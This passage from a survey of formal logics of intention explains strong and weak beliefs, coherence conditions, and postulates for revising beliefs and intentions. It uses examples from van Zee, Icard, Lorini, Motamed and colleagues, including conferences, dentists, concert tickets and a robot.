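The last condition brings back the problem of Little Nell, because Dudley's belief that his rescue will succeed seems to make the rescue unnecessary. The solution is to separate strong beliefs, which the agent holds whatever she plans to do, from weak beliefs, which she holds on the assumption that she does everything she intends.

Van Zee and colleagues define strong and weak beliefs in a logic of branching time. The formula do(a)_t means that the agent does a at time t. □₀ φ means that φ is true on every history open to her at time 0, and ◇₀ φ means that it is true on at least one. Her strong beliefs are sentences built from □₀ and ◇₀, along with everything that follows from them. Her weak beliefs are everything that follows from her strong beliefs together with do(a)_t for each intention (a, t). Dudley strongly believes that Nell can be safe, but only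 weakly believes that she will be. His planner uses the strong beliefs, so he still has a reason to rescue her.

Weak beliefs also make it possible to express a patient's belief that she will go to the dentist although she could stay at home, which Rao and Georgeff's logic could not do. The patient weakly believes that she will go, and strongly believes that staying at home is possible.

Icard, Pacuit and Shoham, who gave the first formal version of the database view in 2010, allowed plain predictions among strong beliefs, which are the beliefs that don't depend on intentions. Van Zee and Doder object with the example of a researcher in Luxembourg who can afford only one of two conferences, in New York in July or in The Hague in August. Suppose she believes she will go to The Hague, because it is cheaper, but intends to go to New York. This combination is coherent in the 2010 logic, although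 her beliefs become contradictory once we add what she intends. A prediction about her own travels depends on her plans, so it should not count as a strong belief.

### Two conferences and one budget

For Icard, Pacuit and Shoham, a set of intentions I is coherent with an agent's beliefs if the beliefs allow

◇ ⋀_{(a,t) ∈ I} pre(a)_t,

where pre(a)_t means that the precondition of a holds at t. There must be a possible history on which the preconditions of all her intended actions hold. Suppose the researcher intends to attend both conferences, and the precondition of each trip is that the budget covers it at the time. She has three possible histories:

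| July | August | Enough money for New York in July? | Enough money for The Hague in August? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | at home | yes | no |
| at home | The Hague | yes | yes |
| at home | at home | yes | yes |

If she stays at home in July, both preconditions hold, because she hasn't spent anything. Her intentions therefore count as coherent even though she can't carry out both. The condition is too weak because it lets her meet the preconditions of her actions by not performing them. The counterexample in *Consistency Conditions for Beliefs and Intentions* (van Zee, Dastani and colleagues, 2015) has the same structure as the last row. A robot intends to fetch the newspaper, bring it to its owner and make breakfast, and all three preconditions hold on a history where it does none of these things.

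The researcher is capable of going to New York in July. If she doesn't go, she will be capable of going to The Hague in August. In symbols, the first two of these formulas are true and the third is false:

- ◇₀ do(New York)₀
- ◇₀ do(The Hague)₁
- ◇₀(do(New York)₀ ∧ do(The Hague)₁)

Each trip occurs on some history, but no history contains both, so we can tell whether a set of intentions is feasible only by checking the actions together. Under weak realism, intentions defined as choices pass this check automatically. But a database holds its entries separately, so it needs an explicit condition that they are jointly feasible.

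The 2015 repair required the agent's beliefs to be consistent with both the preconditions and the results of all her intended actions. But a result can come about without the action, as when a neighbour brings in the newspaper. By 2020 van Zee and colleagues had instead given each sequence of actions its own precondition. If pre(a, b)_t holds, there is a history on which the agent does a at t and can then do b. Her intentions are coherent if her strong beliefs don't rule out a history on which the precondition of the whole sequence holds. Any actions can fill the gaps between the intended ones. For the two conferences, the formula is ◇₀ pre(New York, The Hague)₀. It implies that she can attend both, but she believes she can't, so her intentions are incoherent.

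This condition requires only that a patient who intends a filling not rule it out as an option, whereas Rao and Georgeff's sub-world condition required her to be certain that it was one.

### Changing plans

When an agent learns something or adopts a new intention, van Zee and colleagues have her revise her strong beliefs first. They use the standard AGM postulates, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, which require her to accept the new information and otherwise change her beliefs as little as possible. Her intentions have no influence on this step, since that would be wishful thinking. She then revises her intentions in accordance with five postulates:

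1. The resulting intentions are coherent with her strong beliefs.
2. The new intention is among them if it is coherent with those beliefs on its own.
3. If she can add the new intention without giving anything up, she keeps all the old ones.
4. She acquires no intentions except the new one.
5. She drops no more than she has to, so restoring any dropped intention would make the set incoherent.

Suppose the researcher intends to go to New York and then adopts the intention to go to The Hague. The second postulate requires her revised intentions to include going to The Hague, and the first requires her to drop the trip to New York. If she had also planned to visit a colleague in New York, which she can only do if she attends the conference there, she has to drop the visit too.

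The outcome can depend on whether an agent takes in new information and a new intention together or one after the other. In another example from van Zee and colleagues, someone intends to go to the dentist and then out to eat. She learns that she can't eat after the dentist, and decides to see a film instead. If she revises for both at once, she keeps the dentist and replaces the meal with the film. If she first takes in only the information, she must drop either the dentist or the meal, and the postulates allow her to drop the dentist. When the film then replaces the meal, she is left with only the film, though she could have kept the dentist as well.

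Van Zee and colleagues prove a representation theorem that describes exactly the revision methods that satisfy the postulates. Each method corresponds to a plausibility ranking of models for every state of belief and a selection function for every set of intentions. The revised beliefs are those that hold in all the most plausible models compatible with the new information. The selection function then picks the intentions that survive. The theorem covers beliefs and intentions up to a fixed date, and a further theorem extends it to repeated revisions, in which the ranking changes. Icard, Pacuit and Shoham had already stated a theorem of this kind, but van Zee and Doder found that it fails for beliefs that contain □ or ◇, and so for beliefs about what is possible.

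The 2020 theorem is informative about beliefs because it derives a ranking from postulates that don't mention one, but for intentions it nearly restates the five postulates, since the selection function has to meet five conditions that repeat them. No ranking explains why an agent keeps one intention and drops another. Suppose the researcher could afford both conferences until the university cut her budget. The postulates let her keep either one. Van Zee and colleagues also construct a specific method that gives priority to earlier intentions, so it would send her to New York even if The Hague mattered more to her.

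### Creating and removing intentions

Dates don't require a database. Lorini, van Ditmarsch and de Lima (2010), in *A Logical Model of Intention and Plan Dynamics*, keep intention as choice and replace "at some time" with a number of steps. If ○ means "at the next moment" and α stands for "the agent does α", then the intention to do α in n steps is

Iⁿ(α) = Choice ○ⁿ α.

An intention to act in three days becomes, a day later, an intention to act in two, as long as nothing intervenes. Two operations change what the agent intends. The first, gen(α, n), makes α true n steps from now in all her chosen histories, and the second, rec(α, n), makes α false there. Each operation takes one step, so if the patient decides on Monday to see the dentist in three days, on Tuesday she intends to see him in two.

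Lorini and colleagues prove that creating one intention doesn't create others, and that removing one doesn't remove others. So a patient who forms an intention to take the last free appointment doesn't thereby intend to keep someone else out, even if she is certain she will. But she also doesn't thereby intend to take the bus, even if it is her only way to the clinic.

This logic determines exactly what the agent intends after each operation, which the postulates often leave open, but it has no test of coherence. Its axioms let the agent know her own choices without requiring her to believe that what she chooses is possible, so the researcher can create intentions to attend both conferences while believing that she can afford only one. The operation that removes intentions is too strong, because rec(α, n) makes α false in every chosen history. A patient who gives up her intention to see the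 dentist on Thursday therefore chooses not to see him that day, and can't simply become undecided.

### When success is only likely

In van Zee and colleagues' logic, an action performed in a given state always has the same result. *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments* (Motamed, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) allows several possible results with different probabilities. In the paper's example, Theo has five dollars and wants to go to a concert tomorrow. A ticket costs five dollars. If he goes to the ticket office today, he has at least a 90 per cent chance of getting in. If he stays at home, there is at most a 1 per cent chance that the venue will send him a free ticket. He then considers buying a five-dollar drink tomorrow as well. He can do both only if he stays at home and the venue sends him a ticket.

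Motamed and colleagues therefore set a threshold θ. An intention is coherent with an agent's beliefs if some model of those beliefs contains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that fulfils the intention with a probability above θ. With θ = 0, Theo may intend both the concert and the drink. With θ = 0.05 he may not, so if he adopts the intention to buy the drink, he has to give up the concert. The threshold also affects his weak beliefs. If he intends to go to the concert and θ is 0.05, he weakly believes that he will have no money left tomorrow, because the policy of waiting for a free ticket no longer counts. He also has to drop this intention if a friend tells him that the band has become famous overnight, which lowers his chance at the ticket office to 1 per cent.

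A threshold for everything an agent intends, taken together, puts an awkward limit on how many things she may intend, even when there is nothing wrong with any of them. Suppose she has ten independent errands, each with a 90 per cent probability of success whatever she does. The probability that all ten succeed is about 35 per cent. With θ = 0.5, she may intend six of them but not seven.

Motamed and colleagues prove representation theorems for beliefs and for intentions, with intentions ranked as well. In the version that a computer can apply, each intention has a list of progressively weaker fallbacks, and the agent adopts the first one that is coherent with the new intention. The agent always accepts the new intention, even if it is impossible, which leaves the agent with a contradictory intention. Under van Zee and colleagues' postulates, the agent would have kept its old intentions instead,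 and Motamed and colleagues plan to change their postulate to match.

Their intentions can be any sentence about the course of events over a limited number of steps, such as "I apply for jobs until I succeed", instead of a pair of an action and a time. This brings back the side-effect problem. With θ = 0.05, Theo believes that he will have no money if he gets to the concert as intended. "I go to the concert" and "I go to the concert and have no money left" are then equivalent relative to his beliefs. Revision treats equivalent intentions alike, so the theory can't distinguish Theo from someone who also aims to be broke.

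*Rational Revision of Group Intentions* (Motamed, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to groups. In one example, Alice and Bob have to finish an article. Alice intends to write the proof, and Bob intends to write the introduction and then discuss the result, which he can only do once the proof exists. These intentions are weakly coherent, because Alice and Bob can act in a way that fulfils them all, but they are not strongly coherent, because Bob's ability to fulfil his own depends on what Alice does.

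### Intentions without reasons

The database records what the patient will do and when, but not why. Suppose her sister fills the tooth on Wednesday. The visit to the dentist on Thursday is still possible, so by the third postulate the patient must keep the intention, even though it no longer has a purpose. Cohen and Levesque's agent, by contrast, could drop a persistent goal once she believed she had achieved it. Making "the tooth needs a filling" a precondition of the visit would misuse preconditions, which are meant to state what makes an action possible. The need for a filling is the patient's reason for going, and a patient with healthy teeth can visit a dentist too.

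If instead the clinic cancels the appointment, she drops the intention, and nothing in the database leads her to look for another dentist. Van Zee and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the purposes for which agents form intentions, and that an agent with goals could replace a failed intention, whereas their agent can only discard it. The planner outside the database has to find the replacement.

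The lack of reasons also affects what she may do to carry out her intentions. In another example from van Zee and colleagues, a robot intends to buy food and then adopts the intention to buy cleaning equipment two steps later. It has money for only one, but it could rob a bank in between. This makes the two intentions coherent, so the robot keeps both and weakly believes that it will rob the bank. The robbery is a necessary means, but the robot doesn't intend it because it isn't in the database. Van Zee and colleagues suggest giving the robot the strong belief that it can't rob banks, or removing robbery from its available actions. Either change would prevent the robbery, but would treat something the robot has good reason not to do as something it can't do.

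*Postulates for revising BDI structures* (Grant, Kraus and colleagues, 2010) keeps desires alongside beliefs and intentions and gives postulates for revising all three. Van Zee and colleagues note that this work has no counterpart to their ranking of models. They also expect that adding goals to their own system would blur the line between the database and the planner, because a database that replaced failed intentions would be doing part of the planning.
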